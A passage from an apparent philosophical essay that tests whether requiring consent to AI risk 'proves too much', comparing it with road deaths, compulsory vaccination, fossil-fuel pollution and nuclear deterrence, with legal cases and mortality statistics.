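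The size of the risk does not explain the students' refusal. The United States had about 240 million inhabitants in 1985, so a thousand deaths a year would be an average risk of one in 240,000 per person. On Calabresi's figure, the risk from cars was about one in 4,400. Philosophers distinguish between judging a risk *ex ante*, by each person's prospects beforehand, and *ex post*, by the harm to those who suffer it. Ex ante, the deity's offer is better than the car for almost everyone, if the gift is good enough. The students were probably judging the offer ex post, thinking of a thousand particular people dying in agony.

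Calabresi's question can be used against the charge about AI as well as for it. Someone who makes the charge assumes that society is right to accept cars, and gives up the rule about consent. A student who is sure that the deity's offer is wicked could instead keep the rule and conclude that society treats cars wrongly. The student must change one of the two judgments to be consistent, but consistency alone does not determine which.

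### How many people cars kill now

Road crashes killed 1.16 million people in 2025, according to the World Health Organization (WHO) press release *Road deaths fall by 21% globally* (2026). The 21% in the title is the fall in the death rate since 2011. The number of deaths fell by 9%, according to the corrected wording in iRAP's *WHO new data*. WHO's *Road traffic injuries* (2026) reports that low- and middle-income countries have 92% of the deaths but only about 60% of the vehicles.

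An American's lifetime odds of dying in a motor-vehicle crash are one in 101, according to the National Safety Council's *Your odds of dying from an accidental opioid overdose*, which uses data for 2024. The council counted 42,789 deaths that year, or 12.6 per 100,000 people, and 79 years at that rate add up to about 1%. For the person exposed, this is as large as a 1% risk of death from anything else. *National Safety Council Projects 12% Decrease in U.S. Traffic Fatalities in 2025* (ProgramBusiness, 2026) gives the council's preliminary figure for 2025 as 37,810 deaths. If the rate stayed that low, the lifetime odds would improve to roughly one in 115.

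The same table gives lifetime odds of one in 492 for dying as a pedestrian and one in 3,093 for dying as a cyclist. Together these make about one in 425, or 24% of the whole crash risk. The true share is probably a little lower, since some of those deaths, such as from a cyclist's fall, involve no motor vehicle. Worldwide, pedestrians made up 23% of road deaths in 2021 and cyclists almost 6%, for a total of about 29%, according to Down To Earth's *Road traffic deaths declined overall but those of cyclists and pedestrians rose*. The WHO also says that more than half of the dead were not in a car, but that figure includes motorcyclists, who account for nearly a third of all road deaths and who chose to travel by motor vehicle.

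These numbers are a problem for the view that people have a right against risk except when the risk is small. American pedestrians and cyclists die at a rate of about 3 per 100,000 people a year, three times the higher of the common thresholds. Yet no individual driver imposes a risk near that threshold on any one person. If the country's 241 million licensed drivers share responsibility for those roughly 10,000 deaths, each has about a one in 24,000 chance of killing a pedestrian or cyclist in a given year, spread over everyone the driver passes. The threshold would therefore permit driving if it applied to each driver's risk to each passer-by, but forbid it if it applied to driving as a whole. Almost everyone thinks driving as a whole is permissible, so they must be relying on something other than the size of the risk.

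### Fletcher's reciprocity of risk

They may be assuming that most people now drive, and so impose on others the same risks that others impose on them. In *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, the legal scholar George Fletcher (1972) built a theory of accident law on this idea, which he called reciprocity. Two airplanes flying near each other create roughly equal risks of a collision, so neither owner should have to pay the other for an ordinary accident. An airplane flying over a house is different, because the homeowner doesn't endanger the pilot. Under Fletcher's rule, victims have a right to compensation when the risk that injured them was greater in degree than, and different in order from, the risk they imposed in return.

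The principle behind the rule is that everyone has a right to as much security as is compatible with the same security for everyone else. People who take up a dangerous activity waive some of that security by doing so. "If we all drive, we must suffer the costs of ordinary driving," Fletcher writes. This gives him a substitute for consent that doesn't require asking anyone, because a court can look at what the victim was doing.

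The rule works well for two careful motorists. Each endangers the other about equally, and if they collide through nobody's negligence, neither owes the other anything. A drunk driver imposes more risk than he receives and must pay for the harm he causes. A heavy SUV and a small hatchback are harder to judge, because the SUV endangers the people in the hatchback more than the hatchback endangers the people in the SUV.

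A pedestrian imposes almost no risk on a motorist, so the rule gives an injured pedestrian a claim even if the motorist drove carefully. Fletcher lists motoring, air pollution and oil spills among the useful activities that endanger outsiders in this way. He cites *Elmore v. American Motors Corp.*, in which the California Supreme Court held that a carmaker could be liable to bystanders for a defective car and stressed that bystanders cannot protect themselves. Carmakers can pass the cost of this liability on through higher prices, and then motorists as a group pay for the danger they create.

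But many pedestrians also drive. Fletcher considers only what the victim was doing at the time, so a motorist hit while walking to her parked car counts as a pedestrian. Over a year, though, she may endanger others about as much as they endanger her. If so, it is less obvious that the drivers around her have treated her unfairly.

That answer does not work for someone too poor to own a car, who walks everywhere and never puts a motorist at risk. Nine in ten British households were in roughly this position in 1934. Non-drivers are now a minority in the United States, and Fletcher admits that his theory has difficulty with minorities. He asks whether everyone has to take up crop dusting before its risks count as reciprocal, or whether half the community is enough. If half is enough, people who cannot afford a car lose their claim once half their community has bought one. The safer reading is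 that a risk is never reciprocal for a person who takes no part in the activity. But Fletcher sees a problem with this too, because no two people do exactly the same things and somebody must decide which risks count as the same kind. He leaves open whether the risks from cars and bicycles do.

Even on the safer reading, the non-driver has no right to stop the traffic. Fletcher thinks a community may need to distribute risk unequally, and that the law should then tax a useful activity through damages rather than prohibit it. His theory therefore avoids the objection that it proves too much, since it allows driving without everyone's agreement. It also explains why it is unfair to make injured pedestrians bear their own losses whenever traffic does more good than harm. Fletcher thought most American courts still took that cost-benefit approach.

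Slavny (2024), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, rejects the theory because he finds no compelling moral reason why unequal risk should matter in itself. He argues that two other considerations override it: how far each party could have avoided the risk, and who benefits from the activity that created it. Hansson's rule of mutual advantage likewise depends on benefits as well as risks.

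This can change the verdict on a pedestrian who orders deliveries every day, because she gains a good deal from the traffic that endangers her. It does much less to weaken the claim of someone too poor to drive. He benefits from buses and food delivered by truck, but Norton points out that rebuilding American cities for cars made other ways of getting around worse. He can hardly avoid the traffic, since he has to walk beside it to get anywhere.

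## Vaccines and compulsory risk

Vaccines are a poor example for arguing that requiring consent proves too much, because doctors usually ask for consent before giving them. An adult can refuse a flu shot, and parents decide for their children, as they do with surgery. The person who bears the risk of a side effect also gets most of the protection. If a parent's agreement counts for a child, most vaccinations satisfy even a rule that gives each person a veto.

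The charge that requiring consent to AI risk proves too much has to rely on two exceptions. Some laws penalise people for refusing a vaccine, so those who agree to it don't do so freely. And the oral polio vaccine contains live virus that can spread to people who never took it.

### The five-dollar fine

In February 1902 smallpox was spreading in Cambridge, Massachusetts. State law let a town's board of health require vaccination when it judged this necessary for public safety. The Cambridge board ordered it for every inhabitant who had not been successfully vaccinated since March 1897. Vaccination was free, and an adult who refused had to pay $5, about $150 in today's money. Henning Jacobson, the pastor of a Swedish Lutheran church, refused. A court fined him and ordered him held until he paid.

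Jacobson appealed, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law by seven votes to two in *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905). He had offered to prove that vaccination quite often caused serious injury and occasionally death, and that no doctor could tell in advance whom it would hurt. He also said that a childhood vaccination had made him suffer for a long time. Justice John Marshall Harlan's opinion, reprinted by FindLaw, gave little weight to most of these claims, but his main answer did not depend on disproving them. He argued that if a general fear of injury justified an exemption, no legislature could enforce vaccination, however severe the epidemic. Everyone else in Cambridge could claim the same exemption, and Harlan would not give one person or a minority "the power thus to dominate the majority".

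Philosophers later made much the same complaint against the individual veto when they described the problem of paralysis. But unlike a pedestrian who wants to stop the traffic, Jacobson wanted a veto over what happened to his own body, and by using it he endangered other people. *Victims, vectors and villains* (Jamrozik, Handfield and Selgelid, 2016) points out that infants and people with weak immune systems often cannot be vaccinated and depend on the immunity of those around them. They have not agreed to the risk from an unvaccinated neighbour. An individual veto forbids the board from exposing Jacobson to the vaccine and forbids Jacobson from exposing his neighbours to smallpox, but whatever the board does about him, somebody bears a risk without consent.

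The size of the penalty matters too. The law did not authorise anyone to vaccinate Jacobson by force, so he could refuse and pay a $5 fine. A pastor could pay that more easily than a labourer, for whom it was perhaps three days' wages. But no payment can exempt anyone from a risk that an AI system will kill everyone.

The Massachusetts law is a fairly good example of collective consent. Elected legislators passed it, and a local board applied it when an epidemic came. Voters could also reject such laws, and according to a footnote to the opinion, the Swiss had defeated a national compulsory law in a plebiscite in the early 1880s. But majority authorisation needs limits. In 1927 the Supreme Court cited *Jacobson* when it allowed Virginia to sterilise Carrie Buck, whom the state had labelled feeble-minded, against her will. Harlan had set one limit in *Jacobson*, writing that the courts could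 step in if an adult's state of health would make vaccination "cruel and inhuman in the last degree".

### Polio from the oral vaccine

The oral polio vaccine contains weakened polioviruses. The virus multiplies in a vaccinated child's gut, provoking an immune response, and the child sheds it in stool for some weeks. Where sanitation is poor, other children swallow it. This may give them some protection, but nobody asked their parents for consent. In a well-vaccinated community, the virus soon runs out of people to infect. Where many children lack immunity, it can spread for a year or more, mutating as it copies itself. Some mutations undo the changes that weakened it, and it can then paralyse people just as wild polio does.

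The vaccine can also paralyse a recipient or a close contact without any such chain of infections, at a rate usually estimated at about one case per 2.7 million doses. Outbreaks have no fixed rate per dose, because their number depends on how many children nearby lack immunity. According to WHO's *Polio Global update* (2026), circulating vaccine-derived viruses paralysed 463 people in 2024, 245 in 2025 and 95 in 2026 up to late July. Wild poliovirus paralysed 52 people in 2025, on WHO figures, so vaccine-derived viruses caused nearly five times as many cases that year. Both numbers are far below the estimated 350,000 cases a year in the late 1980s, before the global campaign with the oral vaccine began.

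A child paralysed by vaccine-derived poliovirus is a bystander, like the fruit dealer Giuseppe Mazza under New York's wires, except that the vaccine itself could have protected her. Some parents refuse the vaccine, but many children go without it because no vaccinator reached them. Health Policy Watch's *Wild Poliovirus Transmission Persists in Afghanistan and Pakistan* reports vaccine-derived cases in 13 countries, in areas where few children have had the vaccine.

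The injected polio vaccine is safer because it contains killed virus, which cannot spread or regain its strength. The United States has used no other polio vaccine since 2000. But it costs more than the drops, needs trained staff and does less to stop the virus spreading between people. Parents in a place with active polio could reasonably accept the drops to protect their children and neighbours, while parents in a rich country without polio would have little reason to. Hypothetical consent to the drops therefore depends on where people live.

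Health agencies are also changing the drops. Type 2 virus caused 227 of the 245 cases in 2025, and scientists have engineered a new type 2 vaccine that is less likely to regain the ability to paralyse. Biological E, an Indian manufacturer, expects to make 600 million doses of it a year, according to the Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Polio News* (2026). The official target is to stop type 2 outbreaks by 2028.

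### Compensation without fault

Congress created the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program in 1986, when lawsuits were driving manufacturers out of the American market. An injured person files a petition against the health secretary in the U.S. Court of Federal Claims and does not have to prove that anyone was at fault. The health department reviews the medical records and may concede the claim. Otherwise, the two sides can settle, or an officer of the court called a special master decides the case.

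The hardest thing to prove is usually that the vaccine caused the injury. The government's Vaccine Injury Table lists injuries for each vaccine and the period within which they must appear. The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA) runs the programme, and its *Data & Statistics* (2026) explains that if an injury fits the table, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government shows that something else more likely did. Other claimants must show that the vaccine more likely than not caused their injury. The programme pays reasonable lawyers' fees even for many claims that fail.

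The money comes from a tax on vaccines. PolicyRisk (2026) puts the tax at $0.75 per dose and the trust fund at about $4.6 billion, and gives limits of $250,000 for a death and $250,000 for pain and suffering. In effect, everyone who gets a vaccine pays a small insurance premium to cover the few people it injures. The 1986 act also covers some bystanders. A person who never took the oral polio vaccine can claim after catching polio, directly or indirectly, from someone who took it. The programme has awarded compensation for 158 of the 310 petitions about that vaccine.

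By 1 August 2026 it had found 13,310 petitions compensable, dismissed 13,360, and paid out about $5.6 billion, including lawyers' fees. For petitions filed from 2006 to 2024, HRSA counts 11,050 compensated claims against 5.65 billion doses distributed. HRSA describes this as about one per million doses, but its figures give nearly two. About 60% of awards are settlements in which the government has not accepted that the vaccine caused the injury, and excluding these lowers the rate to 0.8 per million. Neither figure measures the true rate of harm, because some injured people never file.

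Claimants have done better recently than the long-run totals suggest. Pearlman (2025), in *Report from the Department of Justice*, reports that 1,452 of the 1,713 cases decided between June 2024 and November 2025 were compensated, or about 85%. People with injuries from Covid-19 vaccines have to use a separate scheme for emergency countermeasures. That scheme has been far less generous, and a right to claim is worth little to an injured person if the claim almost always fails. HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026) shows 8,004 decisions by June 2026 and only 90 claims paid.

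The main programme was still paying claims in 2026, with 928 awards in the first ten months of the fiscal year, but federal vaccine policy had become unsettled. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, had questioned vaccine safety for years before taking office. In January the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) stopped recommending several vaccines for all children, and in March a federal court put the new schedule on hold. The Congressional Research Service's *CDC’s Updated Childhood Vaccine Schedule* (2026) discusses how the changes could affect compensation, because the law requires the secretary to cover vaccines that the CDC recommends for routine use in children. In October, according to The Straits Times' *US Health Secretary Kennedy launches new push on vaccine injuries*, Kennedy's department began a wider effort to study and record reported injuries.

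### Frick's million children

Compensation comes after the harm, so it does not explain why a health authority may start a programme that it knows will kill somebody. Contractualists, who follow the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, hold that an act is right only if it can be justified to each person it affects. They compare the strongest objection any one person has to each option, and do not let many small objections add up to outweigh a large one. That seems to give the person who dies from a vaccine a very strong objection to the programme.

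*Contractualism and social risk* (Frick 2015) defends mass vaccination within this theory. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) sets out Frick's main example before criticising it. In the example, a virus will kill one million children unless the authorities produce one of three vaccines.

- Vaccine 1 saves every child but permanently paralyses one of each child's legs.
- Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death. Whether it fails for one child has no bearing on whether it fails for another.
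- Vaccine 3 is certain to save 999,000 children unharmed. It is also certain to fail for the other 1,000, whom doctors can name in advance because of their genes.

Ex post contractualism compares the complaints people will have once the outcome is known. About 1,000 children will die under Vaccine 2, and the chance that none will (0.999^1,000,000) is effectively zero. A child who dies has a much stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg, so Vaccine 1 is the right choice on the ex post view.

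Under ex ante contractualism, the strength of a complaint depends only on a person's prospects, so each complaint is discounted by the improbability of the harm. Each child's complaint against Vaccine 2 is therefore only 0.1% as strong as a complaint against certain death, which makes Vaccine 2 preferable to Vaccine 1. Vaccine 1 is still preferable to Vaccine 3, because the 1,000 children with the wrong genes face certain death with Vaccine 3, so their complaints are not discounted.

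Frick's main argument is based on what someone would choose for one child alone. Rüger calls this child Ann, and values full health at 10, life with a paralysed leg at 8 and death at 0. Vaccine 1 is then worth 8 to Ann and Vaccine 2 0.999 × 10, or 9.99. Anyone who cared only about Ann would choose Vaccine 2, and the same holds for each of the other 999,999 children. If a child dies, the authorities can truthfully tell the parents that they did what was best for that child given what they knew.

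The same reasoning applies to more realistic programmes. Take a disease that never kills but often leaves children deaf, and a vaccine against it that kills one child in a million. If 100 million children take the vaccine, about 100 will die. The ex post view seems to forbid this, because a dead child has a stronger complaint than a deaf one. The ex ante view permits it, provided that protection from deafness is worth a one-in-a-million risk of death for each child. The two views can agree on a vaccine that prevents more deaths than it causes, because somebody dies either way and Scanlon lets the number of people affected decide between equally strong complaints.

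Ex ante reasoning also seems to permit monstrous experiments. Suppose doctors can develop a perfect vaccine only by performing fatal experiments on 1,000 of the million children, chosen by lottery. Before the draw, each child has a 99.9% chance of full health, the same as under Vaccine 2, but once the draw is held, the doctors know which 1,000 children they have to kill.

Frick replies that each step of a plan must be justifiable to everyone at the time someone takes it. The draw passes this test, but the experiments fail it because, once the children have been chosen, the doctors can no longer tell them that the plan is in their interest. Vaccine 2 passes because no later step requires anyone to act against a known child.

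Rüger thinks Frick still gives too much weight to whether anyone knows the victims' names. Suppose doctors have identified the 1,000 children whom Vaccine 3 cannot save, and then a computer failure destroys the list. Ex ante contractualism now permits Vaccine 3, although just as many children are doomed. Frick accepts something close to this. If finding the doomed children would be very expensive, he allows the authorities to go ahead without looking, as long as there are justifiable limits on what they should spend. Without that condition, a health agency could make a dangerous programme permissible by declining to study who was at risk.

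In Rüger's other example, a villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes, and someone must choose where he shoots. If he shoots at the one box of ordinary glass, he will kill the person inside. If he shoots at the 25 boxes of heavy glass, they will crack and disfigure the people in them, reducing each life's value from 10 to 9.5. If the person choosing can see who is in the ordinary box, contractualists agree that the hostage in it must be spared. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage's prospects are slightly better when the villain shoots at the ordinary box (9.62 against 9.52), so ex ante contractualism implies that the person inside should be left to die. Examining each step separately doesn't avoid this result, because there is only one step and nobody knows who the victim is when it happens.

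Rüger concludes that contractualists should amend the ex post view instead. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, proposes counting both the harms that happen and the risks people live under. But Rüger also grants that the hostages, if anyone could ask them, would want the villain to shoot at the ordinary box. That gives someone who cares about hypothetical consent a reason to accept Frick's answer, however unpleasant.

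### What justifies a vaccination programme

Compulsory vaccination is justified mainly because it improves each person's prospects. The smallpox outbreak of 1901 to 1903 killed 270 people in Boston, about one inhabitant in 2,000, and vaccination would probably have improved Jacobson's own chances as well as his neighbours'. Harlan's exception for an adult whom vaccination would clearly harm fits the same principle, since that person's prospects would be worse. Jacobson could still object that the fine interfered with his body and his judgment, but he could not complain that Cambridge sacrificed him for other people, because his own prospects were better too.

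Knowing that a prospect is better requires some measurement of the risk. The vaccine scientist Peter Hotez, quoted in KSL's *RFK Jr. tasks researchers with studying vaccine injuries*, says that American monitoring detected heart inflammation in about one in 20,000 young men after some Covid vaccines. It also detected blood clots after another vaccine, at a rate of about one in 500,000. A parent or regulator can weigh figures like these against the danger of the disease, but nobody has such figures for a new AI model.

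Compensation plays a smaller part, because a payment of $250,000 would not make it permissible to kill someone. It shares the cost of bad luck among the people who benefit from vaccination, and it matters most for bystanders. Unlike a vaccinated child, an unvaccinated child in a place without wild polio bears a risk from the oral vaccine and may get little protection from it, so Frick's argument about Ann does not apply directly to her. The American compensation programme would at least let her claim. Few of the countries where these outbreaks now occur have a similar programme, and the case for the oral vaccine is weaker there than the case for a measles shot.

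Vaccination therefore counts against a rule requiring every exposed person's consent, but it does little to justify imposing a risk of unknown size. An AI company could argue that its systems will cure diseases that would otherwise kill the people it endangers. To make as strong a case as a vaccination authority can, it would have to show that each of those people is more likely to live if it goes ahead.

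## Fossil fuels and air pollution

A vaccine usually improves the recipient's prospects, and a doctor normally asks for consent first. A child who lives downwind of a coal-fired power station may benefit from the electricity, but nobody asked her parents to consent to the smoke, and filters could have removed most of it. A consent test that condemns the power station may therefore be correct. If so, fossil fuels are a poor example for arguing that requiring consent proves too much.

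### How many people the smoke kills

The Lancet Countdown, an annual review of climate and health led by University College London, estimates that outdoor air pollution from fossil fuels has caused an average of 2.78 million deaths a year since 2016 (reported in Gândul, *Raportul Lancet Countdown 2026*, 2026). That is about one person in 2,900 each year, and more than twice the number who die on the roads. This annual risk is about 35 times the higher of the two thresholds for acceptable risk that Hansson reports.

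Researchers estimate deaths from fossil fuel pollution rather than counting them one by one. They start with a map of fine particles less than 2.5 micrometres across, called PM2.5, based on satellite data, ground measurements and atmospheric models. They combine it with a map of where people live, then apply a dose-response curve, which gives the extra risk of dying from heart disease, lung cancer and a few other illnesses at each level of pollution. *A comprehensive review/expert statement on environmental risk factors of cardiovascular disease* explains that the curves come from cohort studies, which follow large groups of people over time. If 125 people die of heart disease in a city where 100 would have died in clean air, the researchers attribute 25 of the deaths to pollution. Finally, they estimate how much of the pollution came from fossil fuels.

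Published estimates of deaths from fossil fuel air pollution differ nearly fivefold. *Source sector and fuel contributions to ambient PM2.5 and attributable mortality* gives 1.05 million deaths in 2017, with a range of 0.74 to 1.36 million. *Climate change and human health in the urban environment* describes a workshop where the atmospheric chemist Jos Lelieveld presented a figure of 5.1 million a year, with a range of 3.6 to 6.3 million. The ranges do not overlap, because Lelieveld's total for all outdoor pollution, 8.3 million, is about twice the total behind the lower estimate, and he attributes 61% of it to fossil fuels, compared with 27% in the lower estimate.

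Lelieveld's total includes deaths from ozone, but the choice of curve can affect an estimate more. *The 2023 report of the Lancet Countdown on health and climate change* (2023) put the fossil-fuel toll at 1.2 million in 2020, and *The 2024 report of the Lancet Countdown on health and climate change* (2024) put it at 2.09 million in 2021. The estimate rose because the researchers had adopted new curves, which showed the toll falling from 2.25 million in 2016. The latest edition gives an average of 2.78 million, higher than all of these, so the researchers have probably revised the method again.

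The share of deaths attributed to fossil fuels depends partly on how they are counted, because each added unit of pollution raises the risk of death by less at high concentrations. Suppose air pollution causes 3,000 deaths a year in a city, and half of the pollution comes from fossil fuels. One could attribute deaths in proportion to pollution, which would assign 1,500 to fossil fuels. But removing the fossil fuel pollution might prevent only 1,000 deaths, with the remaining dust and wood smoke still causing 2,000.

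Even the lowest of these estimates, 1.05 million deaths, implies a yearly risk of about one in 7,000 for the average person, which is 14 times the higher threshold.

### Deaths from a warmer climate

Burning fossil fuels also kills people by warming the planet. In their 2026 edition, the Countdown's researchers estimated for the first time how many heat deaths climate change had caused. They compared estimated deaths with those expected at the temperatures the world would have had without human-caused warming (Hindustan Times, *How climate crisis is hurting India more than the world*). Mail & Guardian's *Climate change puts SA’s young and old at greater risk* (2026) reports that heat was associated with about 541,000 deaths a year from 2016 to 2023, and that climate change accounted for 68% of them, or about 370,000 a year, and for roughly 508,000 in the record year of 2023.

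These figures could be too low or too high. They leave out deaths from floods, hunger and infectious disease, but they also do not subtract the deaths from cold that warming prevented. The Lancet Countdown's *2025 report* (2025) estimates that wildfire smoke killed 154,000 people in 2024, but some of those fires would have burned without warming. Fossil fuels cause most of the warming, and farming and deforestation cause much of the rest. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so many of the people today's emissions will harm have not been born.

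### Britain and India

Since the Industrial Revolution, Britain has emitted over 1,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels for each of its current residents, compared with about 40 tonnes for India. The average Briton still emits roughly twice as much each year as the average Indian.

Air pollution killed 28,000 people in the UK in 2022, and 55% of those deaths came from fossil fuels, according to LSHTM's *Climate change inaction costs millions of lives each year, report warns*. That makes the yearly risk from all air pollution about one in 2,400. In India, air pollution killed more than two million people in 2023, according to the Health Effects Institute's *State of Global Air 2025*, a risk of at least one in 720. The gap between the two countries is narrower for fossil fuels alone, because the Indian total includes deaths from the smoke of household stoves, many of which burn wood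 or dung, and fossil fuels cause only a little over a third of India's deaths from outdoor pollution.

Most of India's air pollution comes from within India, so Britain is not to blame for it. The unfairness is largely between Indians. A family in an air-conditioned flat uses far more coal power than a street vendor, who breathes the smoke all day. They can both vote for a government that promises cleaner air but cannot individually veto a power station.

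Heat harms people in other countries who had no such vote. In 2025, it cost Indian workers potential earnings worth 4.2% of the country's GDP, compared with 0.2% in Europe. Farm work accounted for about two-thirds of the hours India lost. A farm labourer in Bihar got little of the wealth that British coal created, has no vote in Britain and imposes almost no risk on anyone there. Stella Hartinger, a co-author of the Countdown, says in Health Policy Watch's *Climate Change Is Here and It’s Killing Millions* that the vulnerable countries that contributed least suffer most. The labourer is a good example of this, though India as a whole is an imperfect one because it is now the third-largest emitter in total.

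### Exit and compensation

Air pollution is harder to avoid than traffic, because a pedestrian can sometimes take another street but everyone has to breathe. According to the Health Effects Institute, 36% of the world's people live with more than 35 micrograms of PM2.5 per cubic metre of air, seven times the World Health Organization's guideline. An air purifier helps indoors, for those who can afford one, and moving somewhere cleaner may mean giving up a job.

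Compensation is rare because victims can seldom show that pollution harmed them, let alone whose pollution it was. *The 2021 report of the Lancet Countdown on health and climate change* mentions a 2020 ruling that is thought to have led to the first death certificate listing air pollution as a cause, that of Ella Adoo-Kissi-Debrah, a nine-year-old British girl. Even with such a finding, a family would struggle to sue the thousands of drivers whose exhaust their child had breathed. Governments could set up a no-fault fund like the American one for vaccine injuries, but instead they spent $956 billion on net fossil-fuel subsidies in 2023, according to Down To Earth's *Two-thirds of climate-linked health indicators have reached unprecedented levels globally*.

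Countries harmed by warming have had little more success. The 2015 Paris Agreement has a clause on loss and damage from climate change, but the governments that adopted it agreed that the clause provides no basis for liability or compensation.

### The 2025 advisory opinion

In 2023 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice what states must do about climate change, and what the legal consequences are if they fail. The court answered unanimously on 23 July 2025. According to the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025), every state must act with due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate, whether or not it has joined a climate treaty. A state breaches this duty if it fails to take the measures within its power, including regulating private companies, but not simply because harm occurs. The court expects more of a state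 when the harm is more likely or more serious, when the science is clearer and when the state has greater means.

Failing to take appropriate action over fossil-fuel production, exploration licences or subsidies may be a wrongful act. The wrong is the failure to act rather than the emission itself. New York's judges drew a similar distinction in 1889, when they objected to the lighting companies' negligence but not to electric light.

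Some governments argued that nobody could hold a single state responsible for damage that all states helped to cause. The court replied that the duty covers small contributions that add up to significant harm, and that scientists can estimate each state's share. A polluter therefore cannot escape this duty by spreading a risk thinly over enough people.

A state that breaks its duty must stop, and it may owe full reparation, which can mean rebuilding, money or an apology. An injured state seeking reparation has to prove "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the wrongful act and its damage. The court rejected some participants' claim that this was impossible for climate change, and it also rejected others' request that it presume the link. Scientists can often link a heatwave or a flood to warming, but the claimant must still show how much of the damage comes from a particular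 state's breach. If the exact loss is uncertain, judges may award a lump sum in exceptional cases.

The ICJ's opinion is not binding (IISD, *UN Initiates Follow-up to ICJ Opinion on Climate Change*, 2026). In May 2026 the General Assembly backed it by 141 votes to 8, with 28 abstentions (UN News, *General Assembly backs historic World Court climate crisis ruling*, 2026). The United States, Russia and Saudi Arabia were among the eight that voted against it (SDG News, *Climate Governance Is Expanding*, 2026), so the largest oil producers are unlikely to pay willingly.

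The court said that states must sometimes notify and consult one another in good faith. This gives a threatened country a hearing, but the court did not make emissions depend on other countries' consent.

### Accepting the verdict

The objection that the consent argument proves too much works only if the other practices the argument condemns were acceptable. A defender can reply that burning fossil fuels was wrong, so condemning it is not a flaw in the argument. Some opponents of nuclear weapons would say the same about deterrence.

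The American libertarian economist Murray Rothbard accepted this conclusion almost without reservation. In a passage quoted on Econlib, he called for courts to forbid putting pollutants into the air. He likened complaints about what this would cost industry to the argument that abolishing slavery would make cotton more expensive.

In *Libertarianism and Pollution*, the philosopher Matt Zwolinski instead rejects the rule because it leads to the problem of paralysis. *Pollution and Minimizing Aggression* replies that enforcing a total ban would also impose on people, so the aim should be to keep both kinds of imposition as low as possible. That seems sensible, but it gives up the individual veto, because some people would still have to breathe smoke they never agreed to.

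How far the verdict is right depends partly on the benefits of fossil fuels. They still supply about 80% of the world's energy. They power hospitals, and manufacturers use natural gas to make fertiliser. Smoke from solid fuels burned in the home killed at least two million people in 2023, and switching to bottled gas, itself a fossil fuel, is one of the quickest ways to protect a family from it. If people had never burned coal, oil or gas, they would probably have been poorer and died younger.

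That is a strong reply to anyone who thinks these fuels should never have been used, but it does not justify deaths that controls would have prevented. In Europe, yearly deaths from coal-plant pollution fell from 103,000 in 2005 to 23,000 in 2020, according to *The 2022 Europe report of the Lancet Countdown* (2022), as power companies burned less coal and governments enforced stricter limits. Europeans did not have to give up electricity. Worldwide deaths from coal pollution fell from 620,000 in 2015 to 507,000 in 2019, largely because of strict controls in China.

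Ignorance excuses some early users of fossil fuels. A mill owner in 1800 could not have known that carbon dioxide would warm the planet, but he could see the smoke. *Differing Perceptions of the Value of Pollution Abatement across Time and Place* (2011) describes how Americans went to court over smoke, soot and stench between 1840 and 1906, and how judges weighed their complaints against business growth. The judges knew that smoke was a nuisance, but not that fine particles could kill people years later. Governments could no longer plead ignorance of climate change by 1992 at the latest, when they adopted a UN treaty on it. More than half of all carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have occurred since then.

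The excuse that nothing else was available is also weaker than it used to be. UN Geneva's *General Assembly backs historic World Court climate crisis ruling* (2026) reports that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, calls renewables the cheapest and most secure form of energy. But he is campaigning for them, and solar power does not yet power most of the world's steelmaking or its airliners. According to Gândul, modern renewables supplied 14.6% of electricity in the most developed countries but only 2.9% in the least developed. A rich government that subsidises coal power therefore has much less excuse than a family that heats one room with coal.

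The claim that people who breathed coal smoke were owed pollution controls, a say and redress is weaker than the claim that nobody should ever have burned coal. The benefits of cheap energy count heavily against the stronger claim, but they don't justify leaving out a filter or refusing to pay damages. The weaker claim is very plausible, and the advisory opinion comes close to it for states.

Someone who thinks that requiring consent proves too much can accept the milder verdict and deny that consent had much to do with it. On this view, the companies did wrong because they killed people to save money on filters, and weighing the harms against the benefits is enough to show that this was wrong. But that comparison doesn't explain why the labourer in Bihar could still complain if coal had done more good than harm overall. His complaint would be that other people took the benefits and left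 him with a risk he never consented to.

But his complaint supports a say in the decision more than a veto, since a veto would let one neighbour close even a clean, well-run gas plant. A critic of AI who relies on the history of coal can therefore demand enforceable limits and a public say before companies go further, but needs another argument for giving each person a veto.

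## Nuclear deterrence

Nuclear weapons come closest to AI in severity among the older technologies cited to argue that requiring consent to AI risk proves too much. A large nuclear war could kill most of humanity within about two years. Coal smoke, by contrast, kills people a few at a time, and a government that changes its mind can still fit filters.

A state practises nuclear deterrence when it threatens to answer an attack with so much destruction that no attacker could hope to gain. Enough weapons must survive a first strike to carry out the threat, so several countries hide missiles on submarines. The enemy must also believe the threat, although carrying it out would do the victim little good after an attack. To make the threat believable, governments keep some weapons ready to launch at short notice, which creates a risk of accidental war. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system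 reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm, and investigators later blamed sunlight reflecting off clouds.

Some risk is part of how nuclear deterrence works, because a deterrent that had no chance of being used would deter nobody. Cars, by contrast, would work just as well if they never killed anybody.

Nine states had 12,241 nuclear warheads in January 2025, about 90% of them American or Russian, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026).

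### Famine far from the war

Radioactive contamination would be worst near the targets. The main danger to neutral countries is soot from burning cities, which would rise into the upper atmosphere, spread around the world, and block sunlight for years.

In 2022 a team led by Lili Xia, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, modelled how six nuclear war scenarios would affect the climate, crops and fisheries. In the largest, 4,400 weapons hit cities in the United States, Russia, China, Japan and western Europe and put 150 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere. The explosions kill 360 million people. Cropland cools by up to about 15°C, and three to four years after the war the world's crops provide about 90% fewer calories. By the end of the second year, about 5.3 billion of the 6.7 billion people in the countries modelled have no food.

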